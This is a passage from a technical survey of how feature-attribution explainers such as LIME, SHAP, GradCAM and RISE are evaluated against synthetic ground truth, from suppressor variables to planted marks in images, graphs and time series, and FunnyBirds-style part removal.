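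They present this result for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but the calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood with a bell-shaped weighting, the features are almost uncorrelated and have nearly equal variance. The covariances are then roughly proportional to the surrogate's weights, so PatternLocal again assigns importance to the suppressor. It therefore needs a fairly wide neighbourhood, which makes it less local.

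On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explainers on the XOR and moving-shape problems, but it did no better than the edge detectors on moving shapes with smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every explainer's settings against the ground-truth pixels of a separate set of images. This makes the comparison between explainers fair, but a hospital couldn't tune them this way on real scans, which have no ground-truth pixels.

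Haufe and colleagues (last revised April 2026) call the underlying requirement the statistical association property. An explainer has this property if it gives nonzero scores only to features that are associated with the target. In the example with $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$, each of the three features is individually independent of the label, so an explainer with the property would have to give zero to $x_1$ and $x_2$ as well. An explainer that gave every feature zero would also have the property. Haufe and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient, though the XOR case suggests that it isn't always necessary.

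### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

The case against crediting suppressors is strongest where people act on explanations. Raising $x_2$ from 2 to 4 for the patient above would change the model's output from 1 to −1, which indicates health, but she would still be ill. Haufe and colleagues warn that explanations which recommend changes to the inputs can include suppressors. They also discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. Suppose an aptitude test overstates the ability of one sex by $n$, and the model subtracts $n$ to correct for this. An auditor who saw the weight might demand that sex be removed from the model. The output for that sex would then be $z+n$ instead of $z$, so the model's output would now depend on sex.

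They also question what it means for this model to "use" $x_2$. As a patient ages, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone alters $x_2$ without altering $x_1$, which never happens through ageing.

But databases and measuring devices can do it. If software fills in a missing age effect with 0, the patient's output rises from 1 to 3. If the hospital buys a monitor that already corrects for age, her blood pressure reading becomes $x_1=1$, but the model still subtracts 2 and classifies her as healthy. An engineer who had read an explanation with a zero for $x_2$ would have no reason to expect either failure. The auditor of the hiring model likewise wouldn't know there was a correction to examine. Both people need to find the weight of −1, though they also need to know the data to understand its purpose.

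Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional Shapley values, which treat features as independent, and observational ones, which respect their correlations, depends on whether the purpose is to explain the model or the data. They tested the first purpose with a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top ones to their averages one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, since a feature's interventional value in a linear model is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. They tested the second purpose on the simulated drug response. With a Lasso model, the observational ranking found more of the 40 true genes. Interventional values did about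 as well when they trained a different regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

Being "true to the data" in this sense is different from meeting the condition of Wilming and colleagues. Suppose $n$ in the blood-pressure example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The patient's scores are:

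| Method | Blood pressure, $x_1$ | Age effect, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Observational Shapley value | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Given only her blood pressure, the expected output is 0.635. Adding the age effect raises it to 1, and the observational value credits $x_2$ with half of that increase. The observational value therefore still credits a suppressor, but the credit is smaller and has the opposite sign. Observational values can also credit a feature that the model doesn't use, as with last year's income in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, and the observational values still gave the index some credit. They point out that this could reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its designers left out.

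*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate about when to use each version, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial and compares both versions in a fairness audit. The two sides disagree less than their benchmarks suggest. Wilming and colleagues accept that a model's dependence on a feature can matter for debugging, and Haufe and colleagues write that different users need different notions of a correct explanation.

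One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that whatever an explainer highlights is related to the target, and benchmarks with suppressors have provided one for LIME, SHAP and most of their rivals. These benchmarks can't show that the explainers describe the model incorrectly, because in the blood-pressure example the scores 3 and −2 describe it exactly. A benchmark based on the model's formula can detect an explainer that gets those terms wrong, and an edge detector would fail it immediately. But even if an explainer scored perfectly on that benchmark, a doctor couldn't conclude from its output that age is related to the disease.

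Explainers could be graded on the linear images against both the signal pixels and the logistic regression's weights, since both are known. An explainer that highlighted the upper right blob in proportion to the weights would fail on the pixels and pass on the weights. Wilming and colleagues compared the explainers only with the pixels, so their results don't distinguish such an explainer from one that is wrong by both standards.

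## Planting a decisive signal in images, graphs and time series

For the tetromino images, Clark and colleagues used only the signal's location as the ground truth. Many tests on images, graphs and time series do the same. The designer plants the signal that determines the class at a known location and records that location in a mask, which is 1 for every pixel, node or time point in the signal and 0 elsewhere. A good explanation should assign importance inside the mask. In CLEVR-XAI, a 2022 benchmark by Arras and colleagues, a network answers questions about a picture of several objects. Each question concerns one object, and an explanation counts as correct if it highlights only that object.

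Baer (2026) includes two measures from CLEVR-XAI in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for testing explanations of time series:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of an explanation's total importance that lies inside the mask, which Zhang and colleagues called precision.
- Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring points that lie inside the mask. If $K$ is the number of points in the mask, as in the example below, this is the precision that Clark and colleagues reported.

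Suppose a series has ten readings and the signal occupies readings 4 to 6. Here are two explanations, each with a total importance of 1:

| | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Reading 6 | Other seven readings | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04, 0.03 and five zeros | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Faint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | About 0.09 each | 0.36 | 1 |

The narrow explanation does well on mass because nearly all its importance is on reading 4, but two of its three highest scores are on that reading's neighbours outside the mask. The faint explanation ranks the readings perfectly, but its mass accuracy is hardly better than the 0.30 that equal scores for all ten readings would give. We can't tell from the mask which explanation is better. If the network uses only reading 4, the narrow explanation is nearly exact.

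In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) criticize CLEVR-XAI and similar image tests for checking the position of the importance but not its size. Their images contain circles, squares and crosses, and in one version the label is a weighted sum of the number of each, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. These weights are the true importances. To check them, they compared them with explanations from LIME, which they trusted partly because it had over 5,000 citations. This check is circular, because researchers would then use the ground truth to test LIME.

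### Two networks trained on the same pictures

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compared two networks so that they didn't have to state exactly how important any feature was. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. Each picture had two correct labels, and they trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

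| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%. The dog therefore matters more to the object network than to the scene network, and an explainer should give it a higher score for the object network.

Yang and Kim claim only that the dog is more important to the object network than to the scene network. The table doesn't show that the dog's importance to the scene network is zero. That network became slightly more accurate without the objects, so they did affect some of its outputs, if only by hiding part of the scene. The table also doesn't show how important the dog is to the object network, or which part of the dog that network uses. Yang and Kim's contrast score is the average importance of the object's pixels in the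 object network minus the average in the scene network. Taking a difference also catches an explainer that gives every pixel a zero, which would do very well on a test that only required low scores for the dog in the scene network.

TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept such as "dog", gave the highest contrast, followed by GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, tended to outline the dog in both networks. This is good evidence against guided backpropagation, but the ranking of the top methods is less informative because nobody knows how large the contrast should be. An explainer that exaggerated the difference would rank above an accurate one.

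Yang and Kim also tried to vary the importance gradually. They trained ten scene networks, pasting a dog into every picture of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies the class when only one class has it, and becomes less informative as more classes have it, until it is useless when all ten do. To check this, they removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forests, a class that had it in all ten training sets. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points for the first six networks and by at most 2 points for the other four. These drops look more like two levels of importance than ten, so they can't show whether an explainer tracks small changes.

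Two further tests compare pictures instead of networks. In the first, which uses the scene network, the pasted object should get less importance than the piece of scene it covers. GradCAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often. For the second, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog picture until adding it to a scene hardly changed the network's output. Most explainers still gave the dog's area much more importance than it had without the dog in over 80% of cases, which Yang and Kim count as a false alarm. But parts of the dog may matter even when the output is unchanged, because its head might raise an output score by as much as its body lowers it. Yang and Kim kept only the positive importance scores, so a correct explanation of such a dog would show the head and look like a false alarm.

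### A mark that the network has to use

The dog and the bamboo both predict the class "bamboo forest" perfectly, so a network could reach full accuracy with either. Yang and Kim addressed this by removing the dog, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that pictures without the dog are unlike the training data, which is also the weakness of a deletion test. They also re-examined a dataset by Adebayo and colleagues, in which dogs and birds each have their own type of background, which was supposed to be the ground truth. A network trained on it was accurate with the animals alone, the backgrounds alone and both together.

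Their solution is to make the original picture useless. They collected photographs of bird species from Flickr, 1,200 for each species, and took pairs that are easy to confuse. Then they did the following:

1. For each photograph, toss a coin and use the result as its new label, whatever the species.
2. Add a mark, such as a watermark, to every photograph with a positive label.
3. Train a network on these photographs and test it on new ones that have gone through the same two steps.

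Consider any rule that ignores the mark. Suppose it identifies the species correctly with probability $a$, and that each photograph keeps its original label with probability $r$. The rule is right about the new label if it got the species right and the label stayed the same, or if it got the species wrong and the label flipped. Its expected accuracy is

$$ra+(1-r)(1-a)\le\max(r,1-r).$$

With a coin toss, $r=0.5$ and the expected accuracy is exactly 50%, no matter how well the rule recognises birds. Memorising the training photographs doesn't help, because the test labels come from new coin tosses. A rule could still exceed 50% by luck, but with 200 test photographs the probability of getting 95% right is about $10^{-44}$. A network that gets 95% right must therefore be using the mark.

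This argument is much stronger than the usual inference from high accuracy, because Zhou and colleagues removed the connection between the label and the rest of the image outside the mark. They also don't need to inspect the network or run it on damaged pictures.

A network can also rely on the absence of a mark. If positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network can use only the top edge and predict "negative" when there is no watermark there. An explainer that highlights the empty top edge of a negative photograph is then right, but a mask drawn around the watermark at the bottom would count this as an error. Zhou and colleagues therefore use one mask that covers every place where any class could have a mark. They say that Yang and Kim overlooked this possibility, as did Adebayo and colleagues.

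### Why the size of the importance stays open

Zhou and colleagues measure relevance mass accuracy, the share of an explanation's total absolute importance that falls inside the mask. They expect it to be close to 1 for networks with over 95% accuracy, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a network's score is $3m+b$, where $m$ is 1 if the mark is present and −1 if it isn't, and $b$ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the bird. A positive score means a positive label. The mark always determines the sign, so the network is 100% accurate. But for a bird with $b=0.9$, the mark contributes 3 and the bird 0.9, so the mark's correct share is 77%. If one part of the bird contributed 2 and another part −2, the bird would have no effect on the total, but the mark's share of the absolute importance would be 3 out of 7, or 43%.

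Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, while an explainer describes the whole score. The argument therefore proves only that the mark has nonzero importance and usually outweighs everything else when the two conflict. It doesn't show which pixels inside the mask matter. The watermark is "IMG" followed by four random digits, and a network might need only the "I".

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and one of five kinds of mark, and 70% passed the 95% threshold. The marks were a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe with altered colours, a stripe with random pixels and the watermark. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. None consistently put nearly all of its importance inside the mask. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside. The masks covered an average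 of 40% of the picture, so random scores would get 40%. Explainers often detected the watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer.

Some of the missing 31% may be correct, since the birds may have affected the scores. A second experiment is more convincing because it tests only whether the share inside the mask rises, rather than how close it is to 1. As a network's accuracy rises during training from 50% to over 95%, the network must come to rely on the mark, so the share should rise too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with the watermark. For the other combinations, the trend was weak or erratic.

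Zhou and colleagues also tried to quantify importance when the bird does predict the label. They treated the marked area and the rest of the picture as two players in a game whose payoff is the network's accuracy. For a perfectly accurate network, the mark's Shapley value is then at least $1.5-r$ of the total.

| Chance of keeping the original label, $r$ | Best accuracy without the mark | Smallest share for the mark |
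|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.5 |

The last row shows a problem with this definition. When every photograph keeps its label, a network can recognise the birds and ignore the mark entirely, yet the mark still gets half the credit. This is because the calculation credits the mark for identifying the label in the data, whether or not the network uses it, much as observational Shapley values gave credit to last year's income. Zhou and colleagues admit the result is counterintuitive. They found that many explanations fell outside the permitted range, but for values of $r$ near 1 this may be weak evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. At $r=0.5$ the definition gives the mark all the credit, even for the network whose score is $3m+b$.

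The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They trained a network with attention, a mechanism that takes a weighted average of the words. Some researchers read the weights as importance scores. The network was over 97% accurate, but articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The average over eleven training runs was 10.3%. This is strong evidence against reading attention weights as the importance of words. The network may still have attended to the right places, because an earlier layer mixes each word with its context and may have passed information about an article to the words next to it.

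Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explainer this way before using it on a real task. A hospital that wants to explain a network that diagnoses cancer from X-rays could first plant a timestamp in its own images, train a network that has to use the timestamp, and check whether the explainer finds it. The images are real apart from the mark. But the explainers' results varied so much between marks that finding a timestamp wouldn't show that the explainer can find a subtle difference in colour. SHAP also became worse at finding the watermark when Zhou and colleagues made the marks less visible, which matters because people most need help with artefacts they can't see themselves.

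### When the network uses less than the mask

Graph neural networks take in data made of nodes and connections, such as atoms joined by bonds, and repeatedly update each node with information from its neighbours. Researchers test explainers on these networks by attaching a small pattern to a larger graph, labelling the graph or its nodes according to the pattern, and taking the pattern as the ground truth. One popular pattern is a "house", a square of four nodes with a fifth as the roof.

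Faber and colleagues (2021) object to many of these tests in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. They favour synthetic data with a known truth, but argue that a good explanation can fail the existing tests and a bad one can pass. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they found:

- **Bias term.** If every graph contains either a house or a cycle, a network can look for houses and answer "cycle" by default. It never uses the cycle, so a correct explanation wouldn't highlight it.
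- **Redundant evidence.** A network may need only part of the pattern. If the roof is the only triangle in the graph, its three nodes are enough to recognise the house. A perfect explanation would then find only three of the five nodes in the mask.
- **Trivial explanation.** Highlighting a node's nearest neighbours may score well because the designer put the pattern there. So may personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk from a starting node visits them. Neither method uses the network's predictions.
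- **Mismatched architecture.** The network's structure may force it to process nodes outside the pattern. For example, a layer that averages over all of a node's neighbours includes those that don't belong to the house.

The first two pitfalls occur in practice. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a graph network built from decision trees, so that people can read its rules. On a dataset with houses and cycles, the network learned to recognise houses and classified cycles as "not houses". On another dataset, where the task is to find the nodes of cycles attached to a tree, it selected nodes whose neighbours have exactly two connections. This rule depends on the neighbours' neighbours but not on the whole cycle. An ordinary graph network might learn different rules, but these examples show that a network can solve the task without using the whole planted pattern.

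The accuracy argument doesn't rule out either problem. Even if only the pattern predicts the label, a network can detect a triangle instead of a house, or the absence of a house instead of a cycle. Zhou and colleagues could extend the mask in a photograph to the place where a mark would have been, but a graph has no such fixed positions, and the absence of a house is a property of the whole graph.

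Whether a missing pattern counts as important depends on the baseline. *DT+GNN* holds that if a network predicts a class through its bias term, no part of the input should count as important. Suppose the network's score is $2h-1$, where $h$ is 1 if there is a house and 0 if there isn't, and half the graphs have one. For a graph with a cycle instead of a house, $h$ contributes nothing when the baseline is an empty graph, but $2(0-0.5)=-1$ when the baseline is the average graph. In line with the second baseline, Clark and colleagues counted the empty place of a missing T as important.

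Faber and colleagues propose designing tasks that avoid these pitfalls. Their code contains three, called infection, community and saturation, the last of which tests negative evidence. In a spreading infection, for example, if a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node and only one shortest path connects them, the network needs the whole path to establish the distance. It also has to rule out a shorter path, so the absence of one is still part of the evidence.

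They tested five explainers: saliency, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and two methods for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. *GraphFramEx* (2022), which compares evaluations of this kind, reports that their networks were 81% to 100% accurate. With the less accurate networks, it is again hard to tell whether a wrong explanation comes from the explainer or the network.

Later benchmarks use real molecules. Tortorella (2025) searches them for patterns that separate the classes, using the Weisfeiler–Leman procedure, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels. Standard graph networks can't distinguish graphs that this procedure can't, so choosing patterns it can detect reduces the risk that a network's architecture prevents it from learning them. The network may still have learned something else, and Tortorella calls the patterns only a proxy for the true explanation.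 The paper provides 15 datasets and code for more than 2,000 others. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) also uses real molecules, with tasks where the reasons for the labels are known, and reports that existing explainers have limitations there too.

*GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates a graph meant to represent a class, instead of using masks, and checks whether the network assigns it to that class with a probability close to 1. This check doesn't require a unique ground truth, but a network may also give such a high probability for a graph unlike any it was trained on, as image networks can for black pictures.

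### Shapes and time series in 2026

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses images of circles, squares and triangles on cartoon backgrounds to test explainers of the GradCAM family, known as CAMs, and the metrics for grading them. Each shape can be filled or empty, which makes six classes. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and all six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds. A network that used only the background would therefore be right about a sixth of the time. The networks reached around 99% accuracy, so they must be using the shapes, by the same reasoning that Zhou and colleagues applied to the birds.

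*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* assumes that the regions the networks use match the mask, but they may use much less. A few corners and a bit of the interior are probably enough to identify a filled square. If a network used only a quarter of the mask's pixels and an explainer highlighted exactly those, the explanation's cosine similarity with the mask would be 0.5. Empty shapes raise the problem of absence again, because a network has to use the pixels inside the outline to detect that nothing fills it. A mask that covers only the drawn line leaves those pixels out.

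These uncertainties affect the main result, a comparison of metrics. Ten explainers produced maps for four networks, and the study measured how well each metric's scores agreed with the maps' similarity to the mask. Average Drop, a widely used metric of how much confidence a network loses when given only the highlighted parts, agreed least. ARCC, the study's own metric, agreed most. It combines a deletion test with measures of how compact and how stable a map is. Compact maps have an advantage here because the shapes are small, so ARCC might do less well where the evidence is spread over the whole picture. Its lead over the deletion test alone disappeared on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds in which explanations are scored by removing parts of the birds.

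The study also found evidence against Average Drop that doesn't depend on the mask. On ordinary photographs, a map with a value of 0.5 at every pixel except two scored about as well on Average Drop as real explanations did, even though it contains no information about the picture.

Baer's package builds each time series as the sum of a background, such as noise or a random walk, and a signal that is zero outside a chosen window, which serves as the mask. Like most tests of this kind, the design assumes that an accurate model relies on the planted signal. Baer warns that this assumption fails if the procedure accidentally creates other differences between the classes.

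The package's own example may contain such a difference. Each series has 100 time points of noise, with a 30-point window that contains a single pulse in one class and an oscillation in the other. The example then standardises the data to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the package does this separately for each series, as is common with time series, the signal also changes the values outside the window. Suppose the pulse raises the average of its series by 0.4 and the standard deviation is then 1.3. Standardising shifts the surrounding noise down to an average of about −0.3. The oscillation goes up as much as it goes down, so the noise around it stays centred near zero.

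The average of the 70 points outside the window would then vary by only about 0.05 between series in the same class. A model could separate the classes almost perfectly from those points alone, and scoring against the mask would count a correct explanation of that model as wrong. Standardising all the series with the same mean and standard deviation would avoid this. A designer could also test for such leaks by replacing the window with identical values in both classes and training a new model on the altered series. If that model does better than chance, the mask is incomplete.

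## Removing parts of synthetic inputs and measuring the model's response

A mask records where the designer put the signal, but the designer still has to assume that the network uses it. To avoid that assumption, one can remove part of the input and run the trained network again. If $f(x)$ is the network's output for an input $x$, and $x\setminus S_j$ is the same input without part $S_j$, the part's true importance is

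$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j).$$

Suppose a network gives a picture of a bird a score of 8 for the correct species, and 3 when the same bird has no beak. The beak's importance is the difference, 5. If the network never learned to use beaks, the score stays at 8 and the importance is 0, even if only the beak distinguishes this species from another. This ground truth is model-based, so it avoids the blame problem.

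Deletion tests on photographs use the same subtraction, but they run the network on damaged images unlike any in its training data. With synthetic data, the designer can redraw the scene without the part and include such scenes in the training data, so that inputs with missing parts resemble those the network was trained on.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) applied this idea to cartoon birds drawn in 3D. Each bird has a neutral body and five removable parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which makes 2,592 possible birds. Hesse and colleagues chose 50 of these at random as species and drew 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints. A human expert named the species correctly in 97.4% of the test images.

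They removed zero to five parts at random in half of the training images. A bird without a tail may fit more than one species, so they trained the networks to give equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

They then tested 24 combinations of networks and explainers. An explainer's score for a part is the sum of its scores for the part's pixels, so it doesn't have to be right about individual pixels. There are three groups of tests:

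- **Completeness.** If only the parts that the explainer marks as important remain, the prediction should stay the same, and if they are removed, it should change. The explainer should also mark enough parts to identify the species, and it loses marks for including parts or background objects that hardly affect the output.
- **Correctness.** The explainer should rank the five parts in the same order as $g_j$. The score is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average Spearman correlation.
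- **Contrastivity.** Hesse and colleagues pick two wrong species that each share two different parts with the bird. When the explainer explains the network's score for one of these species, it should favour the two parts that belong to it.

The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the correctness score converted back to a correlation. RISE runs the network on many randomly masked copies of a picture and gives the most importance to pixels that were visible when the output was high. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches, so it supplies its own explanation.

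| Network | Explainer | Completeness | Contrastivity | Correctness | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| VGG16 | GradCAM | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | GradCAM | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
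| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| BagNet | Its own | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on correctness, so the explainers for ResNet-50 rank the parts only slightly better than chance, although they often identify which parts matter. Hesse and colleagues call correctness a weakness of every method they examined. How the explainers compare also depends on the network. GradCAM ranks the parts better than Integrated Gradients on VGG16 but worse on ResNet-50.

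Hesse and colleagues give LIME a zero for both correctness and contrastivity without measuring either. They use LIME's output only as a map that marks each pixel as important or unimportant, and such a map can't rank the parts. They could have ranked the parts by LIME's coefficients.

One of the most striking results came from a programming error. ProtoPNet classifies a picture by comparing patches of it with prototypes, which are patches from the training images. Its correctness score was 0.24, equivalent to a correlation of −0.52, so it seemed to rank the parts in roughly reverse order. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found a critical error in the published code. Correcting it raised the score to 0.75. The two scores add up to almost 1, as if the faulty code had reversed the order. The score rose to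 0.83, higher than any correctness score in the original study, when they replaced ProtoPNet's rectangular boxes with the more detailed similarity maps from which the boxes are made. Researchers still use FunnyBirds to compare networks of this kind, for example in *ProtoQuant* (2026), so the original 0.24 could still mislead people.

### Silhouettes and outlines

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to three other kinds of data. For the first, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on a black background. Species that had differed only in colour became identical, so they kept one from each group, which left 47. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on photographs and trained new final layers to recognise the silhouettes. Its F1 score for naming the species was 0.89.

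For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance of each point from the bird's centre. A circle would give a flat line, and a long tail gives a peak. Each series has up to 1,251 readings. They classified the series with MultiRocket, which applies thousands of random filters, and then a linear model. To remove a part, they erased it from the picture and retraced the outline. The F1 score was only 0.63.

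Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this low score doesn't invalidate the test, because they measure importance on the model itself. They are right, and this is an advantage over masks, which would be nearly useless for a classifier that makes so many mistakes.

The method depends on removing parts cleanly, which may not happen with the silhouettes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe removing a part by turning its pixels black. Where a wing lies in front of the body, this leaves a wing-shaped hole, whereas a bird drawn without the wing would show its body there. Unless the training silhouettes have the same holes, the network is again responding to damage that was absent from its training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also list the body as a sixth part, although Hesse and colleagues never removed it from the training images.

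The three measures are similarity, AUC and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Similarity is $\sum_j\min(e_j,g_j)$, where the explainer's scores $e_j$ and the true importances $g_j$ each add up to 1, so a perfect explanation scores 1. For the refused loan applicant, explanation A would score 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.85 and explanation B 0.94. AUC is a variant of the AUROC used for the images with a distractor, so guessing again gives 0.5. The KL divergence is 0 for identical lists and grows quickly if the explainer gives almost no importance to something that matters. The ± values are standard deviations between inputs. T-SHAP is a version of SHAP that scores stretches of a time series.

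| Data | Explainer | Similarity | AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT | 0.380 ± 0.429 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Silhouettes | Integrated Gradients | 0.380 ± 0.430 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Silhouettes | Gradient | 0.378 ± 0.427 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| Silhouettes | RISE | 0.343 ± 0.382 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Silhouettes | KernelSHAP | 0.342 ± 1.210 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| Silhouettes | LIME | 0.293 ± 0.164 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
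| Outlines | RISE | 0.522 ± 0.136 | 0.709 | 0.790 |
| Outlines | LIME | 0.442 ± 0.199 | 0.646 | 0.907 |
| Outlines | T-SHAP, windows | 0.424 ± 0.191 | 0.490 | 1.055 |
| Outlines | T-SHAP, regions | 0.386 ± 0.170 | 0.490 | 1.784 |
| Outlines | KernelSHAP | 0.007 ± 0.003 | 0.500 | 5.315 |

On the silhouettes, LIME ranks last by similarity and first by the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP use an algorithm that separates the bird from the background. This gives them a high AUC even if they assign importance to the wrong part of the bird.

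The standard deviations are more informative than the averages here. KernelSHAP's standard deviation of 1.210 is impossible for a score between 0 and 1, and is probably a copying error, because the same number is listed as the standard deviation of its KL divergence. For DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, a standard deviation of 0.43 around an average of 0.38 is close to the largest possible, which implies that at least two thirds of the silhouettes scored either below 0.2 or above 0.8. Few therefore scored near the average, and the differences of 0.002 between these three explainers are meaningless.

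It is strange that any silhouette scored above 0.8 with the plain gradient, because gradients usually vary from pixel to pixel, while the ground truth is constant within each part, and the gradient's AUC is exactly chance level. A possible reason is that a network certain of its answer produces almost blank gradient and ground-truth maps, and that the software counts two blank maps as a match.

How the ground truth assigns importance to pixels may also lower the scores of good explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give every pixel in a part the same value. If that value is $g_j$, a part's total importance grows with its size. For example, if removing a beak of 100 pixels lowers the output by 0.4 and removing a wing of 1,000 pixels lowers it by 0.1, the pixel values add up to 40 for the beak and 100 for the wing, so the wing gets 71% of the total importance. An explainer that correctly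 gave the beak 80% and the wing 20% would have a similarity of only 0.49. Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing one number per part.

On the outlines, RISE is best by all three measures. It hides stretches of the series and records the classifier's response. The ground truth is defined in roughly the same way, so RISE has an advantage over explainers based on other definitions of importance. KernelSHAP's similarity of 0.007 is too low to be an ordinary error. If the true importance were spread evenly over 1,251 readings, an explanation with all its weight on nine of them would score 0.007. Some versions of the SHAP software keep only the ten strongest features by default, which could explain the score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead suspect that KernelSHAP fails because it treats every reading as independent, or because they gave it too little background data.

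They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed a synthetic ground-truth framework for time series before, but Ismail, Gunady and colleagues had already done so in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They generated 70 synthetic datasets, most with 50 features measured at 50 time points, adding 1 to a known block of values in one class and subtracting 1 in the other. The explainers often found the right moments but highlighted nearly every feature at those moments, including the uninformative ones. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) uses synthetic sine waves modelled on 2023 work by Turbé and colleagues, and Baer's package dates from March 2026.

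Ismail and colleagues had already addressed the problem of unfamiliar inputs by replacing each hidden value with a new one drawn from the noise distribution they had used to generate the data. Each new value is normal, but the network was not trained on half-erased blocks. The 2026 framework makes a narrower contribution than claimed, which is to give each stretch of a series a number measured on the trained classifier.

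### Tables with a hundred steps

A table has no background to reveal when one removes a feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore restrict each feature to the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and define removal as lowering a feature by one step of 0.01. They have three features, and the label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6.$$

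The formula comes from Cortez and Embrechts (2013). A neural network trained on about 4 million rows reached an F1 score of 0.98. Only $101^3$, or about 1.03 million, different rows are possible, so if the rows were drawn at random, about 98% of the test rows were also in the training data. The F1 score is weak evidence that the network can handle new rows, but the ground truth doesn't depend on whether it can.

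The explainers scored much higher than they did on the birds. LORE, which fits a decision tree around an input, normally gives rules, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted it to give importance scores.

| Explainer | Similarity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 ± 0.099 | 0.092 ± 0.618 |
| LORE | 0.784 ± 0.177 | 1.204 ± 1.855 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 ± 0.221 | 1.983 ± 2.559 |
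| DeepLIFT | 0.636 ± 0.221 | 2.011 ± 2.559 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 ± 0.229 | 2.315 ± 2.701 |
| LIME | 0.560 ± 0.269 | 3.806 ± 3.535 |

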